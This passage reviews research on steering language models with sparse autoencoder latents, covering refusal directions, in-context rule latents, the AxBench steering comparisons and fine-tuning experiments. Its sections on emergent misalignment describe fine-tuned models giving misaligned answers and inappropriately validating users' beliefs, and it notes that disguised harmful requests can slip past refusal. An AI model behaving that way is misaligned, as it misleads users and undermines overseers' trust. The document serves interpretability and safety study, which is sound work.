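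The training text mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. Public SAE suites that cover only base models may therefore be less limiting than they seem, provided their training text included enough conversations. Without conversations, the direction may be spread over many latents. Kissane and colleagues started the project after one of them found this for the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B, using a Gemma Scope SAE trained on pretraining text. They also cite an earlier decomposition in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in which only combinations of latents steered refusal about as well as the original direction.

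### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A direction computed from harmful and harmless instructions mixes two things that a model might represent separately: that a request is harmful, and that the model should refuse it. Latent 25840 could represent either, because it is active at the end of harmful requests that the model is about to refuse.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched the layers for the best refusal direction and found it at layer 15 in Gemma and layer 11 in Llama. They then took the ten latents closest to that direction from every layer's SAE, using Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They ranked these latents with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a latent took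 its value from a different prompt, and kept the top 20.

Both steps were necessary. Choosing latents by cosine alone worked in Llama but failed in Gemma, probably because it favoured latents near the direction's source layer. Attribution alone often selected irrelevant latents, because it considers only the first word of the reply. Even the combined method could miss relevant latents, since the refusal direction at layer 15 may differ from the one at layer 5. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of candidates depends on how good the original direction is. They also selected the 20 latents separately for each prompt and measured the effect on those same prompts, so the result is weaker evidence that one fixed set of 20 latents controls refusal on new prompts.

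Yeo and colleagues next selected a set of latents for each of seven categories of harmful request. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every set. Changing these shared latents affected refusals more than changing the latents specific to a category, even for requests in that category. The researchers therefore call the shared latents refusal latents and the others harm latents. Suppressing the harm latents reduced refusal-latent activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random sets 100 times as large. This suggests that the models first detect particular kinds of harm and then use that information to determine whether to refuse.

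However, the names depend on an assumption, because a latent for harmful requests of any kind would also appear in all seven sets.

Another of their results supports the name "refusal latents", but not conclusively. They compared harmful requests disguised as innocent ones with plainly worded versions that the model refused. When the model answered the disguised request, the shared latents were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less in Llama than on the plain version. When it refused the disguised request too, the drops were only 18% and 10%. The shared latents evidently follow the model's decision. But if the disguise worked by hiding the harm, a latent for general harm would follow the same pattern. A better test would use requests that the model declines for other reasons, such as the incomplete questions that Joad and colleagues used. A latent that controls refusal in general should be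 active on those too.

### Finding latents for rules inferred from examples

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, carried out all three steps on 23 rules that a model infers from its prompt, including antonyms, translations, verb forms and picking an item from a list. For each rule, they averaged the activations on the arrows into a task vector and used it to steer the model on prompts without examples. They tested every layer of Gemma 1 2B, found the strongest effects in the middle, and chose layer 12 of 18. They had trained SAEs for every layer, so they could examine the one at layer 12.

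They measured steering by the loss, the average of −log of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The loss shows whether the correct answer became more likely, but not how often it became the model's top choice.

Encoding the task vector with the SAE activated more than ten latents on average, most of them unrelated to the rule. The decoded vector also steered less well than the original. Mayne and colleagues' explanation for poor encodings probably doesn't apply here, because a task vector is a plain average of activations and keeps the component they all share.

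Kharlapenko and colleagues partly blame the averaging, because an average of many activations may not resemble any of them. However, encoding each activation first and then averaging the codes worked about equally well as a starting point for their own method. If averaging were the main problem, encoding first should have helped, unless the later optimisation hid the difference.

Gradient pursuit did no better. With a target of 5 or 20 latents, it couldn't produce a vector that was both sparse and effective. Task vector cleaning, developed in response, chooses the coefficients by their effect on the model's answers.

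1. Encode the task vector to get a starting list of coefficients, θ.
2. Decode θ into a steering vector and add it to the arrow in prompts without examples.
3. Compute the loss on the correct answers, plus a penalty on the coefficients.
4. Adjust θ by gradient descent and repeat from step 2. Stop when the number of active latents has stayed the same for 50 rounds.

The quantity to minimise is

−log P(correct answers | W_dec θ added) + λ · Σ|θᵢ|

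where a larger λ favours fewer latents. The researchers used 24 word pairs for the optimisation and another 24 for the evaluation.

Cleaning removed 50–80% of the active latents while roughly preserving the task vector's effect on the loss. It worked in Gemma 1 2B, Phi-3 and two sizes of Gemma 2. In Gemma 1 2B, it removed about 70% of the latents. The codes there started with more than ten latents on average, so at least three would typically remain.

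The formula doesn't require the result to resemble the original task vector, so the method is closer to training a new steering vector from SAE latents than to decomposing an old one. It shows that a few latents can induce the rule, but the task vector may have worked partly through other latents. One way to check would be to start the optimisation from a different rule's task vector. If it still arrived at the same latents, the original vector's contents wouldn't have mattered much.

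### Latents that are active just before the answer

Some of the remaining latents are clearly related to the rule. Kharlapenko and colleagues call them task-execution latents, because they are active on the token immediately before the model applies the rule. In prompts with examples, 89.8% of their total activation falls on the arrows. They also respond to the same relationship in ordinary text. The antonym latent, for example, is active on the "and" in phrases such as "both local and remote", before the second word has appeared.

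The researchers then steered with one latent at a time, testing each on every rule with 32 word pairs. Most of the latents with a strong effect helped with only one rule or a few closely related ones. Translation rules, however, shared a general translation latent and needed a second one for the language. So even within one SAE, some rules may depend mainly on a single latent while others need at least two.

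The researchers describe single latents as partial substitutes for the full task vector. Their main comparison makes it easy to see which rules a latent affects, but not what share of the task vector's effect it reproduces, because they rescaled the effects and set small ones to zero.

Some of these latents may also work by favouring a category of answers. Latent 850 is active before the names of cities and countries, and latent 15554 before words ending in "-ing". Adding latent 850 to "France →" could make "Paris" more likely by making all place names more likely, as Todd and colleagues' capital-city vector seems to do in part. The loss would fall whether the latent favoured all place names or "Paris" specifically, so a better measure would be whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome" and "Madrid". The antonym latent is harder to explain this way, because antonyms have no common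 ending or subject.

Subtracting the latents had much less specific effects. In prompts with 32 examples, subtracting a latent on the arrows often impaired several rules, and subtracting latents unrelated to a rule could still impair it substantially. The evidence that these latents can switch a rule on is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model relies on any particular latent.

The model also relies on other latents to detect the rule. At layer 11, the researchers found task-detection latents, which are active on the answers in the examples rather than on the arrows. For most rules, ablating the detection latent substantially reduced the activation of the matching execution latent at layer 12. The effect was weak for two rules, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

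Reproducing the whole process required far more latents. If a node is one latent at one type of token, such as the arrows, keeping 500 nodes in layers 10–17 preserved about 60% of the model's performance with examples. Ablating only layers 11 and 12 reduced the number of nodes needed for the same result to 10–60. A short list of latents that induces a rule is therefore only a small part of the mechanism the model uses to infer it.

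### Starting from the latents

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving inaccurate health advice, to behave badly in unrelated situations. Studies of it work in the opposite order, starting with thousands or millions of latents and looking for those that cause the misalignment, without first computing a steering direction.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe earlier work by their team at OpenAI. The team compared a model before and after fine-tuning, selected the latents whose activations had changed most, and steered with each one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) report in *BLOCK-EM* that this method identified "persona" latents whose activations predicted misaligned behaviour. Steering with them could cause or suppress the behaviour.

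The latents that change most during fine-tuning may not be the ones that matter most for the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore rank latents by an estimate of their effect on a particular response:

attribution = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the latent's decoder vector, a is the activation on a token of the prompt, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the response's loss changes as the activation moves. The first factor is large if moving along d makes the response more likely. The second is large if the activation already lies unusually far along d.

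For example, suppose one latent's activation is 10 above its average, but its direction barely affects the response (g·d = −0.01). Its attribution is then 0.1. Another latent's activation is only 4 above its average, but its g·d is −0.5, so its attribution is 2. The second latent therefore ranks higher by attribution, though it would rank lower by activation alone.

They isolate the behaviour by subtracting the attribution for a good response to the same prompt and averaging over many such pairs. The formula assumes the gradient stays about the same between a and ā, which can make the estimate poor. It also uses the decoder vectors but not the encoder, so a latent can rank highly without being active. They therefore check the top 100 latents by steering with each one.

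One study compared two ways of ranking latents, by attribution and by activation change. It used 35 pairs of responses from a model trained to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, a problem similar to sycophancy. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by activation change.

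The same latent ranked first in both cases. Adding it to a separate model without the problem raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent tested. These are presumably percentage points, at least for misalignment, since that model initially showed no misaligned behaviour. Some of the increase may be due to chance, because this was the largest effect among up to 200 latents.

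Another reason for caution is that this latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", may set a tone rather than reproduce what fine-tuning taught the model. In web text, it is active on long political arguments. It promotes tokens such as "outrage" and "screaming", and steering with it makes the model write aggressively, often with violent rhetoric. The language model that graded the responses could reasonably count such writing as misaligned, whatever the model being graded had learned about health. The latent clearly has a strong effect on behaviour. Comparing this effect with that of a difference in means between the two models would show how much of the overall change the latent accounts for.

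### Blocking twenty latents during fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether a model could still become misaligned if fine-tuning couldn't strengthen the latents involved. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, its rate of misaligned answers on unrelated prompts rose from 0% to 40%.

They then used a ready-made SAE at layer 20 to select 20 latents in three stages. First, they found the latents whose average activations had changed most. Next, they kept those that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. Finally, they ranked these by the strongest effect each could achieve while keeping incoherent answers within a fixed limit.

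When they repeated the fine-tuning, they added a penalty to the loss:

λ · average of Σ (change in latent k towards misalignment)²

The change is measured relative to the original model on the same text, and movement in the opposite direction is not penalized. With λ at 1,000, the misalignment rate fell from 40% to 21%. With λ at 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Fine-tuning only the layers up to layer 20 avoided most of the incoherence, and misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%.

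Penalising the same 20 latents also worked for other training data. One setting of the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad behaviour, including bad legal advice and insecure code. The models still learned the narrow task, with a relative drop in performance of about 4%. Penalising random latents, or latents chosen only by how much their activations had changed, worked less well or not at all. The 20 latents therefore seem to matter more for the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects than for the narrow task.

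With longer training, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the researchers froze the later layers, so it did not depend on those layers learning to get around the restriction. Replacing the activation at layer 20 with the original model's as the model wrote its answer removed the misalignment, so the cause was already present at that layer. The researchers repeated the search and found new latents there that could steer the behaviour. Penalising the old and new latents together kept misalignment lower.

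The researchers chose the set size of 20, and blocking more latents reduced misalignment further, so 20 is a poor estimate of how many latents carry misalignment. The model also learned other directions at the same layer that had a similar effect. An SAE latent can therefore be enough to cause a behaviour that a model can also learn without it.

### Autoencoders trained on steering vectors

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* trains an SAE on steering vectors instead of activations. It starts with two sets of text, such as medical answers and general ones, then matches each activation from the first set with a similar activation from the second and subtracts one from the other. Matching removes some of the information about the particular word, so more of the difference reflects the context. The SAE has just 16 latents, with about four active for each difference.

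The researchers tested this at layers 13 and 20 of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and layers 15 and 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They chose these layers in advance, at about half and three quarters of each model's depth. Language models described what each latent did when used for steering, then removed the latents that were irrelevant, unclear or redundant. Between two and seven latents remained in each case. For the medical vector at layer 20 of Qwen, the four remaining latents were about cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases.

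To test whether each latent had a consistent effect, the researchers steered responses to 128 instructions and asked a language model to name the main concept that steering had added. They measured how similar those concepts were across instructions. The remaining latents were more consistent than the difference in means in seven of eight comparisons. Filtering explains part of this advantage, since applying the same filter to randomly chosen differences also improved consistency.

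The SAE has a smaller advantage over singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors. That method gave more consistent directions in five of the eight comparisons. However, the SAE separated finer concepts as the researchers increased its size, whereas singular value decomposition gained little from more directions. So the number of parts, reported as two to seven, depends on the size of the SAE and on the filter.

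The experiment still shows that a difference in means can combine several effects. Some of the vectors for unsafe text contained components that worked against their main effect, which may help explain why they steered weakly. But these vectors mostly represent subjects and styles, and the method hasn't shown how a vector for a rule would divide. A task vector would be a useful next test because it might separate into the prompt's format, the expected kind of answer and the rule itself.

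### Which steps each study carried out

The number of latents means different things in these studies, partly because they carried out different steps.

| Study | Behaviour | Direction computed first | Layer sweep | SAE used | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Refusal | Yes | No | Same layer | 1 from the chat SAE matched the direction better than 32 from the web SAE |
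| Yeo and colleagues | Refusal | Yes | Yes | All layers | 20 for each prompt |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | 23 in-context rules | Yes | Yes | Same layer | 50–80% fewer than direct encoding |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Misalignment, undesirable validation | No | No | A middle layer | 1 with a large effect |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Misalignment | No | No | Layer 20 | 20 blocked in training |
| *Disentangling Steering Vectors* | Medical and unsafe text | Yes | No | Trained on differences at the same layer | 2–7 after filtering |

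Only Kharlapenko and colleagues computed a direction, swept the layers and then used an ordinary SAE from the chosen layer. Their study comes closest to a full test, but they don't report how often a single latent changes the answer from one rule's to another's. Their task vectors also come from one kind of prompt, so the latents may partly reflect that prompt format.

The layer-22 vector that made Gemma 3 12B choose risky or safe options would be a good candidate for the same test on a fine-tuned rule, because Gemma Scope 2 includes an SAE for that layer. Researchers could decompose the vector with that SAE and compare the best single latent with the full vector on new questions.

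## Steering with one latent, with several, and with the original direction

Researchers can steer with an SAE without first computing a steering direction. They pick one or more latents from the dictionary, add the latents' decoder vectors to the model's activations, and compare the effect with that of a direction computed from labelled examples. There are three common ways to pick the latents, and the outcome depends largely on which one they use.

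- **By activation.** Researchers look for latents that are active on text with the concept and inactive on other text. Often they simply search the automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a public website, where a language model has described each latent after reading the passages that activate it most.
- **By effect on the output.** They amplify one latent at a time and measure which tokens become more likely.
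- **By attribution.** They use gradients to estimate the effect of changing each latent, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did for misalignment. This avoids a separate steered run for each latent.

### The AxBench comparison

In *AXBENCH* (January 2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues started a dispute over whether SAE latents are any good for steering. Their benchmark uses the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31). At each layer, they took the automatic labels of 500 Gemma Scope latents as the concepts to steer towards. SAE steering used the latent with that label. The other steering methods that needed training data learned each concept from up to 144 examples, half of which were responses GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept.

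For each concept, they steered responses to ten instructions at 14 strengths, using five instructions to choose the strength and five to test it. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it includes the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

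A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects the concept in text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
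| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent with the highest AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing the latent that best detected the concept in the training examples made detection much better but steering slightly worse. Probes show the same gap between detection and steering.

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction to detect the concept and to make the example responses more likely. Like the SAE, it steers with a single vector, so a single vector can do much better than these latents did. The gap between the latents and the difference in means is much smaller. The difference in means did better on 58.7% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win.

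AxBench tests the latent and its label together. If the label is wrong, the latent gets a low score for failing to produce a concept it never represented, while the difference in means is still computed from examples of that concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the SAE result, because the labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

### Choosing latents by what they do

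Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the text that activates a latent may reveal little about how the latent affects the output. They proposed an output score, which takes one steered run per latent to compute.

1. Apply the logit lens to the decoder vector and list the 20 tokens it promotes most.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent strongly amplified.
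3. Find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions, and multiply its probability by (1 − rank / vocabulary size).
4. Subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model.

They also define an input score, the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in the same list of 20. One latent at layer 8 is active on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made a story dwell on a girl's hair.

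Few of the 6,800 latents from the two Gemma 2 models had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were highest in the first half of the network, and output scores were highest in the last third. Latents in the layers between tended to score low on both.

This is a problem when looking for a rule, because rules often steer best in the middle layers. A latent that switches on the rule "give the opposite" has no fixed list of tokens to promote, since the right answer depends on the input word. The prompt "In my experience," also contains no word to reverse. A low output score is therefore weak evidence against such a latent. One could adapt the score by using prompts such as "hot →" and measuring the probability of each prompt's correct answer.

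Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Layer | SAE, Wu and colleagues | SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | SAE, Arad and colleagues, filtered | ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.630 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.401 |

They report a nearly threefold improvement over the original SAE scores, but much of it appears before any filtering. In their own experiment, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest their higher unfiltered scores may come from a different sample of instructions or from unstable ratings by an external language model.

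The order of averaging probably matters too. Wu and colleagues combine the three ratings for each response and then average the scores, whereas Arad and colleagues average each rating over five responses and then combine the averages. Suppose one response gets 0, 2 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another gets 2, 0 and 2. Combining first gives both responses a score of zero, so the average is zero. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, which combine to 1.2. For the same ratings, averaging first can never give a lower score than combining first.

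The filter also drops a concept when its latent fails, without looking for a better latent. The filtered scores therefore cover only the remaining concepts, while the published ReFT-r1 scores cover all 500. Concepts with clear output tokens, such as hair, may be easier for every method, so a fair comparison would score the other methods on the same subset.

### Better labels for the same latents

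In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent-tag pair, they tested whether the share of a post's tokens that activated the latent could predict the tag. Their measure penalised false positives heavily, so it favoured latents that were active almost only on posts with the tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs.

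They steered Gemma 2 9B Chat at layers 17 and 32, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents. On several forums, the average score came close to LoRA's AxBench score of about 0.6 for this model but stayed below the score for prompting. The title's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" therefore holds only for the weaker baselines. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope.

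The new labels changed the difficulty of the task. Prompting also scored higher with them than with the Neuronpedia labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to work into a response than a complicated, automatically generated description. LoRA might have scored higher for the same reason, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train it on the new concepts and instead compared their latents with Wu and colleagues' published LoRA score.

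Their ratings of the concept alone are better evidence that the labels were right. On this rating, steering with the latents did almost as well as prompting on the same concepts, but it did much worse with the Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. This suggests that accurate labels can identify latents that steer, even when the labels come only from activations.

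The judge also made some errors. It gave a concept rating of zero when steering with the "Spain" latent made the model write code comments in Spanish. Some responses that deserved high ratings were still odd. Steering with a "dinosaur" latent made the model suggest dinosaur-themed names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, and the judge gave the response full marks for both concept and instruction.

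The table shows how the three studies differ.

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the concept | Automatic label | Automatic label | User's tag |
| Choice of latent | The one with that label | The same, if its output score is high enough | The one that best predicts the tag |
| Concepts scored | All 500 at each layer | Those whose latents pass the filter | The 50 best matches |
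| Other vector methods tested on the same concepts | Yes | No | No |

Both replies show that some latents steer much better than the AxBench average. But they also drop the concepts that an SAE represents badly, which a researcher who starts with a particular rule can't do. Neither reply compares its selected latents with a difference in means on the same concepts, so only AxBench tests that comparison directly.

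### Whether discovery scores predict effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why a latent can score well on activations and still have little effect on the model's output. Suppose two coordinates of the activation always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but steering along it does nothing. Running more ordinary prompts would not reveal this, because the two coordinates are equal on all of them. Detecting it requires changing the activation or computing a gradient.

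Their alternative is attribution:

attribution = average of g·Δ

Here Δ is the change an intervention makes to the activations, and g is the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability. For steering, Δ is a fixed multiple of the decoder vector. For ablation, Δ removes the latent's contribution, so it is zero on tokens where the latent is inactive.

The October 2026 tests used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE for each model. The eleven tasks included several learned rules, such as naming a country's capital, giving a word's last letter and subtracting two-digit numbers. There were too few antonym prompts for most of the analyses.

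For small steps, attribution matched the measured effect of steering almost exactly, while linear probes typically overestimated it by a factor of more than 100. When Guo and colleagues ablated single latents, attribution predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probes. The probes scored below chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as an error. The probes read only the last token, so they predicted no change for any latent that was never active there.

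To test whether this affects the choice of latent, they took candidates from an existing activation-based method and steered with each one at a strength equal to its highest observed activation. Attribution picked the candidate with the largest effect in 16 of 28 groups of prompts, compared with 3 for the existing method's ranking and 1 for the probe. At five times that strength, the gradient no longer predicted the effect well for most latents, so attribution is better for making a shortlist than for predicting the effect of a strong intervention.

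Guo and colleagues also used each method to select up to ten latents per task, then ablated them together on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes in every combination of model and task. However, they compared only the size of the effect, so a set that made the correct answer more likely when ablated could count as much as one that made it less likely.

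To find latents that switch a rule, the sign matters. A more suitable attribution would use the gradient of

log P(new rule's answer) − log P(old rule's answer)

on prompts where the two rules give different answers. A latent that made both answers more likely would then get little credit.

### One latent against the difference in means

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tested single latents on formatting instructions, which are closer to rules because the right response still depends on the question. Xie ran prompts with and without an instruction, listed the latents most active on the last token in each case, and removed those that appeared in both lists. Removing them matters because the most active latents are often active regardless of the instruction. Latents 1828 and 717, for instance, ranked high on the JSON prompts, but steering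 with them didn't help.

The table compares single latents with the difference in means on the tasks where both have published scores. The AxBench scores use the 0–2 scale. The percentages are from Xie and show the share of responses in the right format.

| Task | Model and layer | SAE latent | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.177 | 0.297 |
| AxBench concepts | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.151 | 0.178 |
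| AxBench concepts | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.322 |
| AxBench concepts | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.158 |
| JSON format | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 43.9% | 97.6% |
| Lower case | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 92.2% | 95.6% |

The difference in means did better every time, although the gap for lower case is negligible. Those percentages are consistent with a test set of 90 prompts, which would make the gap three responses. The lower-case result is striking because the model never wrote entirely in lower case without steering or an instruction, and telling it to do so worked only 80% of the time.

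For JSON, the other two latents did even worse, at 25.6% and 0%, although their labels also mentioned JSON. The labels were no more helpful for lower case, where the two latents that worked had labels about things like audio and punctuation.

Part of the effect on JSON may come from the first word, since every response steered with the difference in means began with "fastjson". Adding that word to the prompt worked less well than the vector, so the vector did more than choose an opening. Adding "JSON" to the prompt instead gave 67.1%, well above the best latent.

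Xie reports that steering with a latent for reasoning worked better on maths problems than steering with the difference in means. Constant steering made the model repeat words, so Xie reduced the strength with each new token. In Gemma 2 2B, the strength started at 600 and fell to about 1 after eight or nine tokens. Xie compares the effect to adding a guiding word to the prompt. The latent seems to start the model on a step-by-step solution that the model can finish without further steering. This is easier than making the model apply a rule throughout a response.

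### Whether an instruction needs several latents

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, argue that one latent can't represent an instruction such as "Translate the sentence to French". They wrote six versions of each instruction, some in other languages, so that the selected latents would reflect the task and not its wording. For each latent, they computed the share of 800 prompt pairs in which adding the instruction turned the latent on. They then steered with the 15 latents that had the highest shares:

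a′ = a + Σ mᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i and mᵢ is its average value when it is active on prompts with the instruction.

Some of the 15 latents have no clear connection to the task. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the top-ranked latents for the French instruction promoted words such as "translation" and "French", and the thirteenth promoted French words. The fourteenth promoted "here" and "Below", and the fifteenth promoted fragments of computer code.

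The results of He et al. may conflict less with Xie's than they seem to, because the two studies set steering strength differently. He et al. add each latent at its usual value, so 15 perpendicular latents of equal strength produce a steering vector 3.9 times as long as one latent does. Xie instead searched for a strength that worked for a single latent. One latent might also have been enough for He et al. at a higher strength, so a fair comparison would use steering vectors of the same total length for one latent and for several.

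*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports an experiment with three latents at layer 20 of Qwen3 1.7B, with labels about philosophy of mind, wonder, and disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts". The researchers added the latents' vectors while the model answered unrelated requests, such as for a soup recipe, and counted the answers that contained philosophical words.

| Latents added | Strength of each | Total length | Answers with philosophical words |
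|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy only | 500 | 500 | 0 of 45 |
| Philosophy only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25 of 45 |
| All three | 500 | about 955 | 32 of 36 |

The difference between one latent and three is 89 percentage points at the same strength per latent, but 33 at about the same total length. Even the 33-point difference is about vocabulary, because the last two interventions reduced the variety of words to less than 40% of normal, and every answer steered with all three latents contained heavy repetition.

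When the researchers subtracted all three latents, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that changed the activations by about as much. Five other sets of three latents, matched for length, never produced this effect in 360 answers, although they often damaged the text in other ways. The kind of damage therefore depends on which latents the researchers subtract.

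The researchers conclude that the three latents can substitute for each other, so the model fails in this way only when it loses all three. The evidence for this is weaker, because subtracting the philosophy latent alone at twice the strength produced the codes in 1 of 90 answers, and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap.

### The effect of a latent can reverse

A single latent can also have different effects at different steering strengths. The same study steered Qwen with the disclaimer latent while asking it questions such as "Are you sentient?"

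| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, disclaimers became rarer, which shouldn't happen if the latent simply controlled them. The model instead wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". Most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed the researchers' test for intact text, so some of the decrease may be damage from steering too hard.

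In a cleaner example from Gemma 2 2B, subtracting a disclaimer latent at a strength of 200 cut the rate of disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, but it also raised the share of answers written mainly as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, with almost no loss in the variety of words. Nothing in the latent's label suggested this change. A search through the 50 top-ranked latents in Qwen found no other coherent case, which the researchers attribute to Qwen's text already breaking down at the strengths that change its style. The search doesn't show that such changes are rare.

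Common fluency checks, which look for very short answers or one word repeated many times, can miss answers that keep repeating whole phrases. In this study, they flagged no problems in some sets of answers whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. A layer sweep that uses such a check could select a steering strength that ruins the text, so the fluency limit should include a measure of repeated phrases or word variety.

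### Removing directions while the model learns

Researchers can also use SAE directions to influence which rule a model learns in the first place. Suppose a model computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. The data can't show whether the model should use x₁ or x₂, and training from zero gives them equal weights. If the researcher sets x₂ to zero during training, w₂ has no effect on the loss and stays at zero. The model learns to use x₁ alone, and it continues to do so after the researcher stops removing x₂.

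Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They use SAE latents or principal components to find directions for unwanted concepts, then remove those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. In their test on emergent misalignment, this reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was fine-tuned on.

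Principal components don't need an SAE, but one component can mix several concepts. SAE latents are usually narrower, but the researcher has to find the right ones among thousands. With either source of directions, the method can block only the directions the researcher has identified. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized 20 latents with a similar aim, and the model eventually became misaligned again along other directions.

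## Why an autoencoder spreads or misses a direction

An SAE's training loss has no term that rewards keeping a rule's direction in one latent. Under quite ordinary conditions, the dictionary with the lowest loss splits the direction across several latents or leaves it out.

### When one latent per context is cheaper

Suppose a rule adds the same direction r to the activation in ten contexts, such as recipes, medical text and source code. Each context also has its own direction cᵢ, and all eleven directions are orthogonal unit vectors. When the rule applies in context i, the activation contains cᵢ + r. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct this sum exactly.

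| | Separate latents | Merged latents |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors | r and each cᵢ | each (cᵢ + r)/√2 |
| Active latents per token | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of the latents' values | 2 | 1.41 |
| Highest cosine with r | 1 | 0.71 |

The merged dictionary has the lower loss under both an L0 and an L1 penalty, but none of its latents is the rule. Steering with one of them adds as much of the context as of the rule, so the latent from recipes would also push a medical answer towards cooking. Averaging all ten decoder vectors works much better, because they all share r but each context appears in only one of them. The cosine of the average with r is

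1/√(1 + 10 × 0.1²) = 0.95

If r is half as long as the context directions, a single merged latent has a cosine of 0.45 with r, and the average of the merged latents has a cosine of 0.85 with r.

The contexts usually occur without the rule too. The merged dictionary then needs 20 latents, ten for the contexts alone and ten for the contexts with the rule, while the separate one still needs 11. A small SAE may not have room for the extra nine, but a large one does, which is why a larger SAE often has several specific latents where a small one has a single general latent. This is usually called feature splitting. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, report that SAEs tend to split what seems to a person like one concept into many latents, and they reproduced the effect in toy models.

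With 20 latents, the number needed to recover r depends on the method. The best single latent reaches 0.71. Subtracting average codes over all ten contexts gives 20 nonzero coefficients, with a participation number of 18. Orthogonal matching pursuit needs only two latents, because a merged latent minus its own context leaves exactly r:

√2 × (c₁ + r)/√2 − c₁ = r

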